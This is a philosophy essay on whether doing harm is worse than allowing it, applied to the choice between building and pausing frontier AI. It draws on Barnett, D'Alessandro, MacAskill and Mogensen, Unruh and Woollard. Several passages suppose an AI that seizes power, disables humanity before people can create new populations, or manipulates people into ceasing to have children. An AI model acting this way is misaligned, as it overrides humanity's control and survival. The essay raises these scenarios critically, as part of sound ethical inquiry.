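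Barnett doesn't deny that someone could make a consistent utilitarian case for delay. They might argue, for example, that AI systems won't be conscious or will cause immense suffering. He complains that supporters of delay rarely defend such a premise.

In the online discussion of Barnett's argument, one reader replied that an AI that seized power by force would probably be a worse successor than one people had designed after long deliberation. Another thought we should delay our replacement until we had studied what AI systems value. Barnett answered that we have no more reason to assume AI rule would be worse than to assume it would be better. He added that delay might entrench human control when AI control would have been better, and that people alive today would keep dying while we waited.

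But even if we are equally unsure about both possibilities, one mistake is easier to correct than the other. People who wait can hand power to AI systems later, but nobody can bring humanity back after a bad handover. D'Alessandro similarly argues that we should put safety before trying to make AI systems moral, because safety measures are usually reversible.

A third reader appealed to the preferences of people who already exist. Most people want humanity to continue, while AI systems that don't exist yet have no preferences we could frustrate. A couple who would rather have a baby than a robot don't wrong the robot by never building it. Barnett replied that if people cared so much about future generations, they would save far more money for them. The reader answered that saving money would hardly affect whether humanity survived, so we can infer little about how much people care from how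 they spend it.

Philosophers are divided as well. Derek Shiller has argued that we should engineer our own extinction to free resources for artificial beings with better lives. Finneron-Burns thinks humanity would end if machines replaced us, even if they had our abilities. She draws on an essay by Bernard Williams, who thought something could matter to us without mattering from the point of view of the universe. In the same essay, he imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that their part of the universe will never improve until they remove us, and he thought we would be right to resist them.

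Barnett accepts that the death of everyone alive would be a disaster, and his argument does not weaken the constraint against killing them. If someone murders a family and a happier family moves into the house, the new family's happiness does not excuse the murder. Similarly, flourishing AI systems might make up for the impersonal loss of later human generations, but not for what the developer did to the people it killed.

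### Moralities that prefer an empty world

D'Alessandro asks whether AI systems that followed deontological rules would be safe. He worries that a morality that gives much more weight to avoiding harm than to providing benefits might favour there being no future people. He notes that every child will experience both pain and pleasure. If helping to cause someone's pain counts as harming them, and helping to cause their pleasure counts as benefiting them, then having a child does both. This harm-benefit asymmetry permits having a child only if the benefits are much greater than the harms, and in most lives they may not be.

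If harm weighs five times as much as benefit, even a life with four times as much good as bad counts against creating the person, because the bad outweighs the good. David Benatar also argues that people should not have children, but he starts from the claim that most lives are very bad. D'Alessandro's version works even if most people are fairly happy. Another version relies on consent, since nobody can agree in advance to the harms that come with being born.

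The principle that forbids a company from blinding Rosa also seems to imply that it would be better if nobody like her were born. Extinction would then count as sparing all later generations from harm. This is awkward for anyone who wants to use the constraint to protect future people.

D'Alessandro doesn't claim that deontologists must welcome extinction. He expects that most people who discovered that their moral theory supported extinction would take this as evidence against that version of the theory, though an AI system might act on the theory instead. But the problem remains unless deontologists can say which part of the theory is wrong.

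One reply is that a constraint forbids each agent from doing harm, rather than requiring everyone to minimise harm in the world. A developer may not kill eight billion people to spare their descendants from pain. D'Alessandro accepts that this is the most popular view, but points out that some philosophers allow an agent to do a smaller wrong now to prevent itself from doing a greater one later. An AI system that followed their view might disable humanity before people could use it to create vast new populations. We judge that the poisoner may not run over a bystander even to stop her earlier act from killing more people, and this counts against their view.

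The argument also depends on counting every pain in a child's life as something the parents did. As in the measles example, parents can bring a child into the world without starting the sequence of events that later makes the child ill. This reply doesn't cover every harm, but it means far fewer of the bad things in a life count against having children.

Another option is to give harm less extra weight. D'Alessandro considers counting harm only twice as much as benefit, which might make having children permissible. He warns that the closer we come to treating harms and benefits equally, the more the theory resembles consequentialism.

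However, harm might need a high weight only when it falls on one person and benefits another. A doctor may give a baby a painful injection without its consent if the baby will benefit a few times more than it suffers. If the asymmetry is weaker within a single life, parents may have children whose lives contain much more good than bad, but a company still may not blind Rosa to make other people richer. The company could object that it gave Rosa her life as well as her blindness. But Kofi's generation could have lived instead, so the blindness wasn't necessary for there to be people at all.

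These replies explain why people may have children, but not why we should want later generations to exist. D'Alessandro imagines an AI system that persuades people, or only their leaders, that having children is wrong. It kills nobody, and the last people die of old age. He would still call this a tragedy if a system with superhuman powers of persuasion had pressured them into it, and a constraint might forbid that kind of manipulation. If people reached the same decision by themselves and nobody suffered for it, the constraint would not apply. Anyone who still objected would have to appeal to the value of humanity or of the lives that future people would have lived.

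## The argument that a ban on doing harm forbids almost everything

If giving extra weight to harm can make having children look wrong, it may make more ordinary activities look wrong too. MacAskill and Mogensen argue that anyone who accepts the usual constraint on doing harm seems committed to thinking that it is wrong to drive to the supermarket or do almost anything else. They don't believe this themselves. Their paralysis argument is a reductio, meant to discredit its premises by deriving something absurd from them. Those premises are the doctrine of doing and allowing and the harm-benefit asymmetry. The case for pausing relies on both, so the argument undermines that case if it works.

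### From the supermarket to paralysis

A trip to the supermarket can change which children other drivers conceive. If it does, everything those children and their descendants do is partly a result of the trip.

MacAskill and Mogensen illustrate this with road accidents. The average American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about three in every 1,000 accidents are fatal, so each driver has roughly a 1 per cent lifetime chance of being in a fatal accident. Once the trip has led to the birth of a hundred drivers who would not otherwise have existed, we should expect about one fatal accident among them. But these drivers took the place of others who would have had accidents too, so we should also expect the trip to have prevented about one fatal accident. The expected numbers of accidents caused and prevented both grow with each generation, perhaps into the thousands or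 millions.

MacAskill and Mogensen use a case they call The Dice of Fortuna to argue that these deaths and rescues don't cancel out. You have a sealed box containing two enchanted dice, and you don't know how many sides they have or who made them. If you shake the box, you get a dollar. If the total is below average, the roll also saves someone's life, but if it is average or higher, someone dies because you rolled. Anyone who accepts a constraint on doing harm should refuse to shake the box, because neither the dollar nor the chance of saving a life makes up for the chance of killing. Driving to buy milk looks like the same gamble with more lives at stake.

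The case is slightly unfair because a roll of exactly the average kills. With two ordinary six-sided dice, the chance of killing someone would be about 58 per cent, so a consequentialist would also refuse to roll. A fair coin would avoid this problem, and most people would probably still refuse to toss it for a dollar.

Invented weights can illustrate why staying at home comes out better. Suppose each death you cause counts 20 against an act, each death you allow counts 1 against it, and each rescue counts 1 in its favour, whether you carry it out or merely let it happen. Suppose also that a thousand unforeseeable deaths and a thousand unforeseeable rescues will follow whether you drive or stay at home. If you stay, you merely allow them, and they cancel out. If you drive, you cause them, so the deaths count 20,000 against the trip and the rescues count only 1,000 in its favour, a difference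 too large for the benefit of getting milk to offset.

Having a much better reason to go out doesn't avoid the problem either. If you save a drowning child, you also become partly responsible for everything she and her descendants do, so the rescue changes the future even more than a shopping trip would. MacAskill and Mogensen conclude that you would have to do as little as possible. You might be able to stay active without affecting anyone by sealing yourself in a bomb shelter, but buying the shelter and travelling to it would affect other people.

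Staying at home also leads to one particular future, so perhaps you do harm even by sitting still. MacAskill and Mogensen accept that people sometimes do harm by keeping still, as in Earthquake, but they think such cases are unusual. They cite Quinn's variation on Explosion, in which Henry will set off the bomb if he stays still, but will also hold a net in place under five falling people. They agree with Quinn that Henry is allowed to stay still, although he would not normally be allowed to kill one person to save five. Staying still therefore seems morally more like allowing a death than causing one. If sitting still did count as doing harm, they suspect the argument would imply that people must do something almost as unpleasant as staying at home, such as following every impulse and never making a plan. Unruh adds that if every option involved doing harm, people would presumably have to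 do as little harm as possible, which could also take over their lives.

### Whether doing good could restore the balance

The trip's harms and benefits would balance if a rescue you carried out had a weight of 20 instead of 1. MacAskill and Mogensen counter this reply with a case called Medicine, in which giving your own rescues that much extra weight would mean using the only vial on one person instead of leaving it for five.

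They go further and claim that saving people yourself has no extra weight. The medicine case alone doesn't establish this, because you should still leave the vial if your own rescues count double. But even with that double weight, the trip would have 20,000 against it and only 2,000 in its favour. The paralysis argument therefore requires only the weaker claim that any special weight for doing good is much smaller than that for doing harm.

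### Effects that nobody can foresee

In 2000, the philosopher James Lenman argued that consequentialists can't know which acts are right, because people can't foresee most of the effects of what they do. He thought people should ordinarily ignore those effects and concentrate on living decently among those around them. Ignoring them would block the paralysis argument, since a shopper can't foresee an accident two centuries later.

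MacAskill and Mogensen ask what "foreseeable" means here. If an effect is foreseeable only when someone could know that it will happen, a drunk driver is allowed to ignore the danger to pedestrians. If its probability must exceed a fixed cut-off, Lenman's view has the problem that Button revealed. If the cut-off instead varies with the size of the harm, Lenman can't dismiss a shopper's effect on the future just because each particular accident is unlikely.

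Unruh points out that we can foresee that some harm will follow without knowing who will suffer it. Suppose someone spills a chemical into a well, knowing that it will eventually leave a poisonous residue but not when this will happen or what the poison will do. The constraint still seems to forbid spilling it.

She does think the constraint has limits. One is that it covers only proximate harms, which in her view are those that are reasonably foreseeable or follow directly from what someone did. When a driver hits a pedestrian, the driver's parents, the neighbour whose chat delayed her and the doctor who cured her of an illness all contributed to the accident, but it would be odd to say that any of these people did harm.

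Unruh concludes that this limit does not prevent paralysis, because a shopper can know that the trip will lead to some deaths. But then it's hard to see how the limit excuses the neighbour, who can know the same about her chat. Perhaps the well is different because the chemical makes the water more dangerous, while neither the chat nor the shopping trip makes the roads more dangerous.

Another of Unruh's limits is the permission to impose small everyday risks, which explains why people may drive and use ovens. This doesn't solve the problem either, because the permission covers only the tiny chance of hitting someone on the way to the supermarket, and the trip is almost certain to lead to deaths eventually. Even if the permission outweighed part of the reason against going, people might still have to do far less than they do now, which Unruh calls partial paralysis.

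### Replacing a rock

Unruh's solution is to add a further limit based on people's ex ante risk. Suppose Ann puts a rock on the rail of a motorway bridge, where it will probably fall onto the traffic. The constraint clearly counts against this. If Ann finds the rock already there and leaves it, she only allows the danger to continue. But suppose she replaces it with an identical rock that is just as likely to fall, though probably at a different moment. If the new rock kills a driver, Ann has done harm, and the driver might have survived if she had left the first rock alone. Yet swapping the rocks did not put any driver in greater danger.

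Unruh thinks driving to the supermarket is like swapping the rocks. For anyone who will be alive in 200 years, the trip seems just as likely to prevent an early death as to cause one. The same reasoning explains why The Dice of Fortuna is a poor comparison. Nobody is in danger from the dice until you shake the box, so shaking it exposes people to a new threat, whereas a supermarket trip leaves future people facing the dangers they already faced.

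She supports this with a case about vaccines. An officer is running a mass vaccination during an outbreak. Two stores hold the same vaccine, and an equal share of the vials in each is contaminated and will cause the disease. Using the second store would be slightly more convenient, but it would almost certainly change who falls ill. The officer seems permitted to use it, even though some of the victims would have stayed healthy if the officer had used the first store.

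This reply's success depends on how far it weakens the constraint. In her thesis, Unruh argues that the reason against doing harm is weaker when nobody's risk increases, and that what remains is too weak to forbid everyday behaviour. But even a weak reason may forbid it when many deaths are involved. Suppose a death you cause counts as 1.1 in such cases, while a death you allow counts as 1. If a thousand deaths follow whether or not you go out to buy milk, the trip is still worse by the equivalent of a hundred deaths, which is far more than getting milk could justify. To avoid paralysis, the difference has to disappear completely or almost completely.

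Unruh (2023), in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, explores this stronger view. On this view, if an act doesn't increase anyone's ex ante risk, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. Sitting still then has no advantage over going out, because we can expect the same number of deaths either way.

The stronger view conflicts with our intuitions about some cases. When Sassan shoots Victor, who was about to be shot by Baxter anyway, he doesn't increase Victor's risk of dying. But it still seems much worse for Sassan to shoot than to stand by while Baxter does. Unruh suggests that our intuitions may reflect uncertainty about such cases, since Baxter might have missed or Victor might have escaped. This is plausible for assassins, but less so for Arms Trader. You could be nearly certain that a competitor will sell the dictator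 the same weapons, and selling them yourself would still seem wrong. A defender of the stronger view could say that you should refuse for another reason, such as not wanting to be an accomplice to murder. This reason would not lead to paralysis, because the shopper isn't knowingly helping a murderer.

Critics might also object that the shopper still knows she will have caused someone's death, and that this knowledge must count for something. Unruh imagines a demon who forces you either to drive to the supermarket or to fire at a sleeping stranger's hand with a gun that has many chambers but only one bullet. The shot will probably harm nobody, but the drive will almost certainly lead to a death in the distant future. If knowing this counted heavily against driving, you ought to fire the gun, which seems absurd.

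She thinks what actually happens matters mainly when we decide who deserves compensation. A patient who falls ill from a vial in the second store may have a claim against the officer, but this doesn't show that the officer should have used the first store. The officer can account for the claim in advance by taking precautions or setting up a compensation fund.

### Limiting the constraint to intended harm

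Chappell proposes a different solution in *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021), and credits the suggestion to David O'Brien. According to the doctrine of double effect, a harm we intend, either as our goal or as a means to it, is harder to justify than a harm we merely foresee. Shoppers don't intend the accidents that follow from their trips, and the accidents don't help them buy milk. If the constraint covered only intended harms, it would not forbid these trips.

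But under this reply, the constraint no longer forbids much of what it was supposed to forbid. The driver in Rescue doesn't intend to kill the walker, and an empty path would suit her just as well. Chappell recognises that most people who believe in constraints will want to forbid her from driving on. The philosopher Howard Nye, who had published a very similar argument in 2014, objected to this use of double effect by comparing small harms used as a means with larger harms caused as a side effect. Breaking someone's finger to save a life, for example, seems easier to justify than saving a life in a way that you know will kill a bystander.

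The proposal would remove the special objection to building frontier AI. Almost no developer intends a catastrophe, so the constraint would not apply even to a developer that knowingly took a high risk of causing one. The developer would still have to show that the expected benefits outweighed the expected harms, but harm it did would count no more than harm it allowed.

Chappell suspects that our intuitions about doing harm mostly depend on how vividly we can picture the victim. We can picture the walker on the path but not someone who dies in a car accident in 2226. If that is the whole explanation, it's doubtful that killing the walker deserves extra weight either. But most people would also condemn whoever poisoned the well, though they can't picture those victims any better. The well seems to differ from the supermarket trip because only the poisoner makes somebody's life more dangerous,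 which fits Unruh's explanation better than Chappell's.

### Building and pausing both scramble the future

None of these philosophers applies the paralysis argument to the choice between building and pausing, but applying it seems fairly simple. Either option will change who is born, and so who has accidents, commits murders or discovers cures in the distant future. Nobody can predict these effects, so they give us no reason to expect more deaths from building than from pausing.

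A supporter of pausing might reply that we would do these harms if we built and only allow them if we paused. This would be a bad argument for pausing. On MacAskill and Mogensen's reasoning, it would count heavily in favour of a pause, but just as heavily against opening a bakery or running a hospital.

It also makes a pause seem more passive than it is. Holding back a model may be a way of allowing harm, but the company's employees still drive to work, hire people and talk to governments, and any of these activities could change who is born. A state that bans training has to pass laws and send inspectors. If ordinary activity is enough to change the distant future unpredictably, pausing changes it too, and neither option avoids doing harm.

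The danger of an AI catastrophe is different because the chances are not balanced in the same way. People can describe how a system might attack its users or help someone make a weapon, and tests can provide evidence about whether it would. Even if, as developers sometimes point out, nobody can predict how advanced AI will affect the world over centuries, it doesn't follow that the good and bad effects cancel out. Similarly, someone who knows a chemical is poisonous can't excuse spilling it by saying that its other effects are unpredictable.

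Unruh's reply to the paralysis argument therefore does not excuse building if building increases people's risk. In the earlier example, building now raised the chance of being killed by AI from 4 to 5 per cent for someone who would live through the pause. This is like replacing a rock on the bridge with a heavier one rather than one of the same weight.

In another of Unruh's vaccine cases, the officer has to decide whether to vaccinate at all. Some vials will cause the disease, but everyone is safer overall if the vaccination goes ahead, and Unruh thinks the officer may order it. The bad vials cause the same disease that the vaccine prevents, so vaccination can lower each person's risk of that harm. A developer might prefer to compare building AI with this case, and the comparison would be a good one if AI mainly protected people from harm caused by AI. But building AI to cure cancer trades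 one risk for another, as the special ambulance did, so on Unruh's view the constraint still applies.

The reply helps a developer most if a rival is about to release an equally dangerous system at the same time. The developer would then be like Ann replacing the rock, because its own system would not make anyone less safe. On the stronger view, its reason not to do harm would be no stronger than its reason not to allow harm. This revives the defence that someone else would have built the system anyway, but only when the rival's system is an exact substitute, which it rarely is.

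A company also cannot rely on compensation as the officer can. It could set up a fund for people injured by its systems, but after an extinction nobody would be left to pay or receive the money.

### Risks to people who do not exist yet

Unruh's talk of the risk to "possible people" raises a problem. Rosa will exist only if we build, so building might seem to increase her risk of every harm she could suffer. If it does, the supermarket trip also increases the risk of harm to everyone who will exist only because of it, and the paralysis argument applies again.

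One answer is to look at the choice before anyone knows who will be born. We have no idea which possible people will exist if we build and which will exist if we pause. Suppose that, as far as anyone can tell, each of them has a one in a trillion chance of living in 2150 under either choice. An ordinary trip doesn't affect their chance of living then and dying early, but building might. Suppose people alive in 2150 would face a 5 per cent chance of being killed by a hidden fault if we build, and a 1 per cent chance if we pause. Building would then make each possible person five times as likely to live in 2150 and be killed by the fault.

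But this method counts being born as exposure to danger. A couple's decision to have a child greatly increases a possible person's chance of living and falling ill. The method also treats extinction as protection, since people who are never born can't be injured.

It seems better to ask how dangerous life will be for whoever exists. If people in 2150 would face a 5 per cent chance of dying from the fault after building and a 1 per cent chance after a pause, building increases the risk to them, whoever they turn out to be. A trip to the supermarket doesn't increase the risk to whoever exists in 2150. Having a child doesn't make life more dangerous for whoever is born, so this version of the reply doesn't forbid parenthood.

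But it compares Rosa's risk with Kofi's. If the two choices produce entirely different people, no one faces a 5 per cent risk under one choice and a 1 per cent risk under the other. Woollard's objection to Principle Q may therefore apply here too, because an act seems to violate a constraint only if it has a victim.

Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, offers a way to answer this by arguing that distant future people already have moral rights as "expected persons", meaning persons who are sufficiently likely to exist. We can owe them something without knowing who they will be, much as a landlord can owe the next tenant safe wiring before choosing that tenant. In one of his examples, people alive now take trivial benefits instead of preventing severe climate damage in 2,000 years. A generation a century from now then solves the problem, so nobody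 in the distant future suffers. Floris thinks the people who took the benefits still wronged those distant people when they chose.

If he is right, a company can wrong the people of 2150 when it releases a faulty model, even if engineers repair the model in time. Unruh's reply can then apply to future people too. A company owes it to whoever lives in 2150 not to make their world more dangerous, and a supermarket trip doesn't violate this duty. But Floris describes what we owe to future people without comparing doing harm with allowing it, so the constraint needs more than his account provides.

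He also thinks that future people's present rights are weaker than those of people alive today. He argues that the value of being an expected person comes entirely from the value of being an actual one, so it must be lower. He concludes that people alive now should have priority when equally important interests conflict. This could help a developer's case, because patients who need a cure are already alive, while the victims of a hidden fault may not be born for a century. But a large harm to future people can still outweigh a small benefit to people today. It's also doubtful that delay alone makes harming people less serious. Planting a bomb that is certain to kill ten people in 200 years doesn't seem much less wrong than planting one that will kill ten people tomorrow.

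Like most accounts of harm, this version of the reply hardly applies to people who will never be born. If building frontier AI leads to extinction in 2035, there will be nobody in 2150 whose life is more dangerous as a result.

### A life in the service of posterity

MacAskill and Mogensen prefer another way to avoid paralysis. Their argument compares the small foreseeable benefits of a trip with its enormous effects on the distant future. Someone who works to prevent an engineered pandemic is also trying to benefit the distant future, and the good they hope to do might be large enough to justify acting. MacAskill and Mogensen write that to escape paralysis this way, "your every motion must be at the service of posterity".

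Buying milk would be permissible only as part of such a life. This is extremely demanding, but MacAskill and Mogensen point out that consequentialism is just as demanding if it is good to add happy lives to the world. They cite Bostrom's estimate that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as saving a million lives. People who believe in constraints often object that consequentialism is too demanding, but they can no longer make that objection if they can avoid paralysis only by accepting a morality that is just as demanding.

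It isn't clear that the escape works, though. Bostrom's estimate implies a future of at least ten thousand trillion lives, so lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point saves 100 million lives in expectation. But the person doing this work also changes who is born. Suppose that 1 per cent of those future people, or 100 trillion, die early in ways that count as her doing. If a death she causes counts 20 times as much as one she allows, acting is worse than doing nothing by the equivalent of 1,900 trillion allowed deaths. To offset this, she would have to lower the risk of extinction by 19 percentage points. A larger future wouldn't help, because it would increase the deaths she causes as well as the lives she saves.

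These figures are only illustrative, and the escape would succeed if far fewer deaths counted as hers. But MacAskill and Mogensen expect that an ordinary act will eventually affect who everyone is. On their premises, then, helping the distant future justifies an act only if the help is large compared with all the harm the act happens to bring about, and few people could help that much. This makes Unruh's solution more attractive, because it stops the unforeseeable deaths from counting against action.

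If the escape works, people who make decisions about AI must devote themselves to the long-run future. Profit would no longer be an acceptable reason to build. Even curing today's patients would not be a good enough reason by itself, since MacAskill and Mogensen hold that an act's near-term benefits can't outweigh its effects on the rest of history. Likewise, the deaths that would occur during a pause would not be a good enough reason by themselves to reject one. Both sides would have to base their arguments on how their choice affects the next thousand years and beyond.

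By Bostrom's reasoning about delay, this standard will usually favour a temporary pause over building straight away if the pause lowers the risk of extinction even slightly. It would not favour every pause, since a company that stopped training and gave its researchers the time off would do no more for future people than a shopper does. And if stopping made a permanent ban likely, or left humanity exposed to a pandemic that AI could have prevented, careful building might protect the future better. MacAskill and Mogensen's way out requires people to choose whichever option they expect to be better in the very long run, but it doesn't settle which option that is.

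## Whether the distinction should carry weight here

Step 3 of the argument, that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, has so far rested mostly on cases such as Push and Rescue. Some philosophers think these cases mislead us. They defend what *Killing and letting die* (2001) calls the Equivalence Thesis, that killing someone and letting someone die are equally bad. If they are right, a death during a pause counts as much as a death caused by AI, and only the equal-weights column in the earlier table of break-even points matters.

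### Two cousins in the bath

*Active and Passive Euthanasia* (Rachels, 1975) describes two men who will each inherit a fortune if a six-year-old cousin dies. Smith drowns his cousin in the bath and makes it look like an accident. Jones goes into the bathroom with the same plan, but his cousin slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones stands ready to push the boy's head back under, but the boy drowns without his help. Rachels thinks neither man behaved better than the other. If letting someone die were in itself less bad than killing, Jones could partly defend himself by saying he only stood and watched, but Rachels thinks this is no defence at all.

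Rachels also argues that killing seems worse than letting die because most of the killings we hear about are murders, while we rarely hear about people letting others die, except when doctors do it for humane reasons. We then blame the act of killing when the motive is at fault. We could make the same mistake about AI if we pictured a greedy company that builds and a conscientious one that pauses. If instead a company paused only to keep the price of its current model high, while its competitor built because it sincerely hoped to cure cancer, the company that paused would not look so admirable.

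In *An Irrelevant Consideration* (1994), Michael Tooley uses an example without bad motives. Two children, John and Mary, are trapped in a machine. If you press a button, John dies and Mary comes out unharmed. If you don't, Mary dies and John comes out unharmed. Tooley thinks it would be best to toss a coin, which would make little sense if killing John were worse than letting Mary die.

Bennett reached a similar conclusion by analysing the distinction, which *Morality and Consequences* describes as the difference between "because he did" and "because he didn't". On his test, the distinction depends on how many of the ways you could have moved would have led to the harm, and he thought it obvious that this number has no moral importance. He also thought it no excuse that the harm would have happened even if you had been unable to act, for example because you were asleep. Someone who could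 have prevented a death and chose not to, he thought, is in a very different position from someone who had nothing to do with it.

Bennett thought killing seems worse than failing to save because we can usually avoid killing people without much trouble, while saving them often takes a lot of effort. On his view, it is worse to be responsible for a harm that we could easily have avoided. This gives a company that pauses a partial defence even if the doctrine is false, because finding a cure for cancer takes years of skilled work. But the defence fails if the company already has a system that could find the cure and only needs to release it.

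McMahan raises a different doubt in a passage quoted on the web page *doing and allowing*. Suppose you can save two people only by killing one. If you refuse, the world loses one more life, with all the good it would have contained. McMahan finds it hard to believe that how you act on a single occasion could matter more than that loss.

### What a matched pair can prove

Kagan also criticizes the doctrine, but he rejects the kind of argument Rachels uses. That argument assumes that if a factor matters at all, it makes the same difference in every pair of cases, as if we could judge an act by adding up separate scores. Moral factors often don't work that way. A promise usually gives you a reason to do what you promised, but a promise to help commit a murder may give you none. Kamm similarly holds that a factor's effect can vary with context.

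The method also gives contradictory results. As Woollard points out in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing II*, the two men in the bathroom suggest that the distinction doesn't matter, while the mountain rescue cases suggest that it does. She quotes Richard Trammell's point that two wines don't necessarily taste the same just because you can't tell them apart after both are mixed with green persimmon juice. Jones's willingness to watch a child die for money is so horrible that it may hide any smaller difference between him and Smith. Neither man has any justification, so we also can't learn from their cases how much justification each would have needed.

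Kamm thinks there is a difference even between Smith and Jones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks we would be allowed to kill Smith, but not Jones, if this would somehow bring the boy back to life. We can apply a less dramatic version of her test to AI. If a company's system attacked a city, most people would expect the company to give up a great deal to repair the damage. They would not expect a company that had paused to give up as much to treat everyone who fell ill during the pause.

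Scott Hill objects that Rachels's cases don't match, because Jones could choose between drowning his cousin and letting him drown, while Smith had no chance to merely let his cousin drown. Hill adds a third man, who finds his cousin already drowning and decides to kill him anyway. Hill thinks this man behaves worse than either Smith or Jones. Hill's case is less convincing than Kamm's test, since the third man may seem worse only because he is so eager to kill.

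Kamm also gives a case that conflicts with Tooley's. A runaway trolley is heading towards five people, and a bystander could turn it onto a track where it would kill five others. Kamm thinks the bystander clearly must not turn it. But if killing and letting die were equivalent, the bystander could decide by tossing a coin.

Both verdicts are plausible, although in each case the same number of people die whatever you do. The difference may be that John and Mary are already in the same trap, while the people on the other track are safe unless the bystander acts. Frontier AI is more like the trolley case, because an unbuilt system threatens no one. But the comparison is inexact, because many of the people AI might kill are also in danger from diseases it might cure.

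Cases like these give the doctrine only limited support because, as Woollard accepts, they show at most that people treat the distinction as important. A critic can still say that people who refuse to kill one person to save two care more about their own innocence than about saving lives.

### Why other people may not use your body

Quinn tried to give the doctrine a deeper basis by arguing that if other people may kill you whenever they stand to gain more than you lose, your body belongs to the human community rather than to you. Frances Howard-Snyder replied that this doesn't explain why the constraint should be on doing harm, because a rule that protected only the upper half of your body would also give you some say over it.

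Woollard fills this gap by distinguishing two ways people can intrude on what is yours. They can intrude through their behaviour, if a chain of positive facts leads from what they do to a harmful effect on your body. They can also intrude through their needs, if morality requires you to put your body or belongings at their service. The doctrine protects against both. Victor's body isn't really his if Bob is permitted to push the boulder onto him. Likewise, Bob's car and body aren't really his if he is required to stop the boulder with his car and die of the snakebite.

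Woollard argues that if people were also forbidden to allow harm, each of us would have authority over other people's lives, because they would have to put their bodies at our disposal whenever we were in danger. Since we would owe them the same, nobody would be free to use their own body. Someone who keeps a spare umbrella while you get soaked beside them may be unkind, but they haven't taken over anything of yours.

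The protection has exceptions. Your garden still belongs to you even if the council may dig it up to maintain pipes, and your ears still belong to you even though other people's voices make your eardrums vibrate. Woollard thinks each exception needs a good reason and must stay limited. She also thinks the protection must still carry some weight in an emergency, because authority that vanished whenever something important was at stake would be authority in name only.

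This gives defenders of the doctrine a reply to McMahan and to the complaint about clean hands. They can say that the person we would have to kill has a say in the matter, and that saving one extra life doesn't entitle us to ignore it. This doesn't require them to claim that the way someone acts is worth more than a human life. Similarly, a company that releases a dangerous system because it expects to save more people than it kills is treating everyone's bodies as common property. The objection is much weaker if the risk is tiny, because the company's conduct is then more like talking near someone's ears.

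Woollard describes her defence as conditional. If our bodies belong to us, morality must include some version of the doctrine, but a full theory would still have to explain why they belong to us. A consequentialist could reply that bodies don't belong to people in such a strong sense, but that we should usually treat them as if they did because doing so has good results. Woollard finds that very implausible, as most people probably would, so her argument makes step 3 hard to reject even if it doesn't prove it.

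### Bodies that do not exist yet

Woollard developed this defence with living people in mind, but it also applies to future people. On her account, an intrusion is an effect on something that belongs to the victim, and the victim doesn't have to exist when the agent acts. Someone who hasn't been conceived has no body to intrude on yet, but the bomb under the playground intrudes on the children it kills, even those born after the man buried it. In the same way, a faulty AI system would intrude on Rosa when it blinded her, even if the company had released it before she was born.

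Unlike a patient before an operation, Rosa can't give permission in advance. This removes one way a developer could satisfy the constraint, but it doesn't weaken the constraint.

People who are never born never have bodies, so the defence doesn't cover them. Woollard thinks we may destroy one rare tree to save several, because a tree, like the paintings in the flood, can't have belongings. Likewise, the absence of later generations may be terrible, but it doesn't intrude on anyone.

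It is also unclear what future people own besides their bodies. Woollard counts unclaimed natural resources as the victim's if the victim is obviously using them. Suppose AI systems take over most of the world's unclaimed fresh water before Rosa is born, and she grows up thirsty. She was not using the water when the systems took it. To say that the company deprived her of something of hers, we would need a theory that already gives each generation a claim to a share of the world's resources. Woollard deliberately leaves such questions open and says that different theories of what belongs to us lead to different versions of the doctrine.

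Protection against being required to meet other people's needs matters more to individuals than to companies. Bob needs it because he has a life of his own to lead. Woollard thinks our authority over our bodies is stronger than our authority over other things, and a company has no body. A moral requirement to spend some of an AI company's money and computing power on medical research would impose on its owners, but much less than a requirement to die for Victor would impose on Bob. A state has an even weaker claim to this protection, because it is supposed to use its resources for its citizens. This may be the true part of Sunstein and Vermeule's view that governments can't act as bystanders.

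One of Woollard's critics objects that she has given two separate arguments, one for the constraint and one for the permission. She admits that the two kinds of intrusion are quite different but thinks they have enough in common to share a name. It helps to separate the two arguments when applying them to companies. People need protection from being killed whether the threat comes from a neighbour or a corporation, so the constraint applies in full to an AI company. But the company can't claim Bob's freedom to let people die, so while it pauses, it may have a duty to help patients with the models it already has. Its engineers are people like Bob, though, and a state that forced them to work on frontier AI would be putting their bodies at other people's service.

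### Parents who refuse a vaccine

Psychologists have a less flattering explanation of why people distinguish between doing and allowing harm, which they call "omission bias". This is a tendency to prefer harmful omissions to acts that are equally or less harmful. In *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (1990), Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people to imagine a flu that would kill 10 in every 10,000 unvaccinated children. A vaccine would prevent the flu but would itself kill some children. Participants gave the highest vaccine death rate at which they would still vaccinate their own child.

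Someone who cared only about the child's survival would accept any vaccine death rate below 10 in 10,000. Many participants set a much lower limit, and the reluctant ones averaged about 5 in 10,000, which means they treated a death from the vaccine as twice as bad as a death from the flu. Participants were even more reluctant when told that the vaccine was dangerous only to a certain group of children and that no test could identify the group, although the overall risk was the same. People might react similarly to an AI system with dispositions that no test can detect, because the missing information may bother them more than the size of the risk.

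Later studies have mostly supported the general finding. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020) repeated a related 1991 experiment online with more than 300 people. Participants read about a tennis player who either recommends food his opponent is allergic to or says nothing when the opponent orders it. They again judged the recommendation more harshly than the silence. In a 2022 meta-analysis, Yeung, Yay and Feldman combined 49 results from 21 samples and found an average difference of 0.45 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77. The effect was stronger for judgements about morality and blame than for decisions like the one about the vaccine. There were also some signs of publication bias, meaning that studies that find no effect are less likely to be published.

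These findings don't show that the doctrine is false. Psychologists can explain how children learn arithmetic without showing that arithmetic is mistaken. We need some reason to think a judgement is wrong before we can call it a bias. Ritov and Baron had such a reason in the vaccine case, because refusing the vaccine makes the child more likely to die. They described the reluctance to vaccinate as overextending a distinction to a case where it is irrelevant, which leaves open whether the distinction is relevant in other cases.

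Woollard's defence doesn't support refusing the vaccine either. The same child faces the risks of both the vaccine and the disease, and a parent who chooses the vaccine is acting for that child, so nobody is using the child's body for other people's benefit. A developer who compares frontier AI with the vaccine has to explain why a company may make such a choice for eight billion people, as a parent may for a child.

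Experiments on framing raise a more serious worry. Some philosophers suspect that doing harm seems worse than allowing it only because we think of one as causing a loss and the other as failing to provide a gain. Kahneman and Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes for a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When told that one programme would save 200 people for certain, 72 per cent chose it over a gamble. When told that 400 people would die under the same programme, only 22 per cent chose it.

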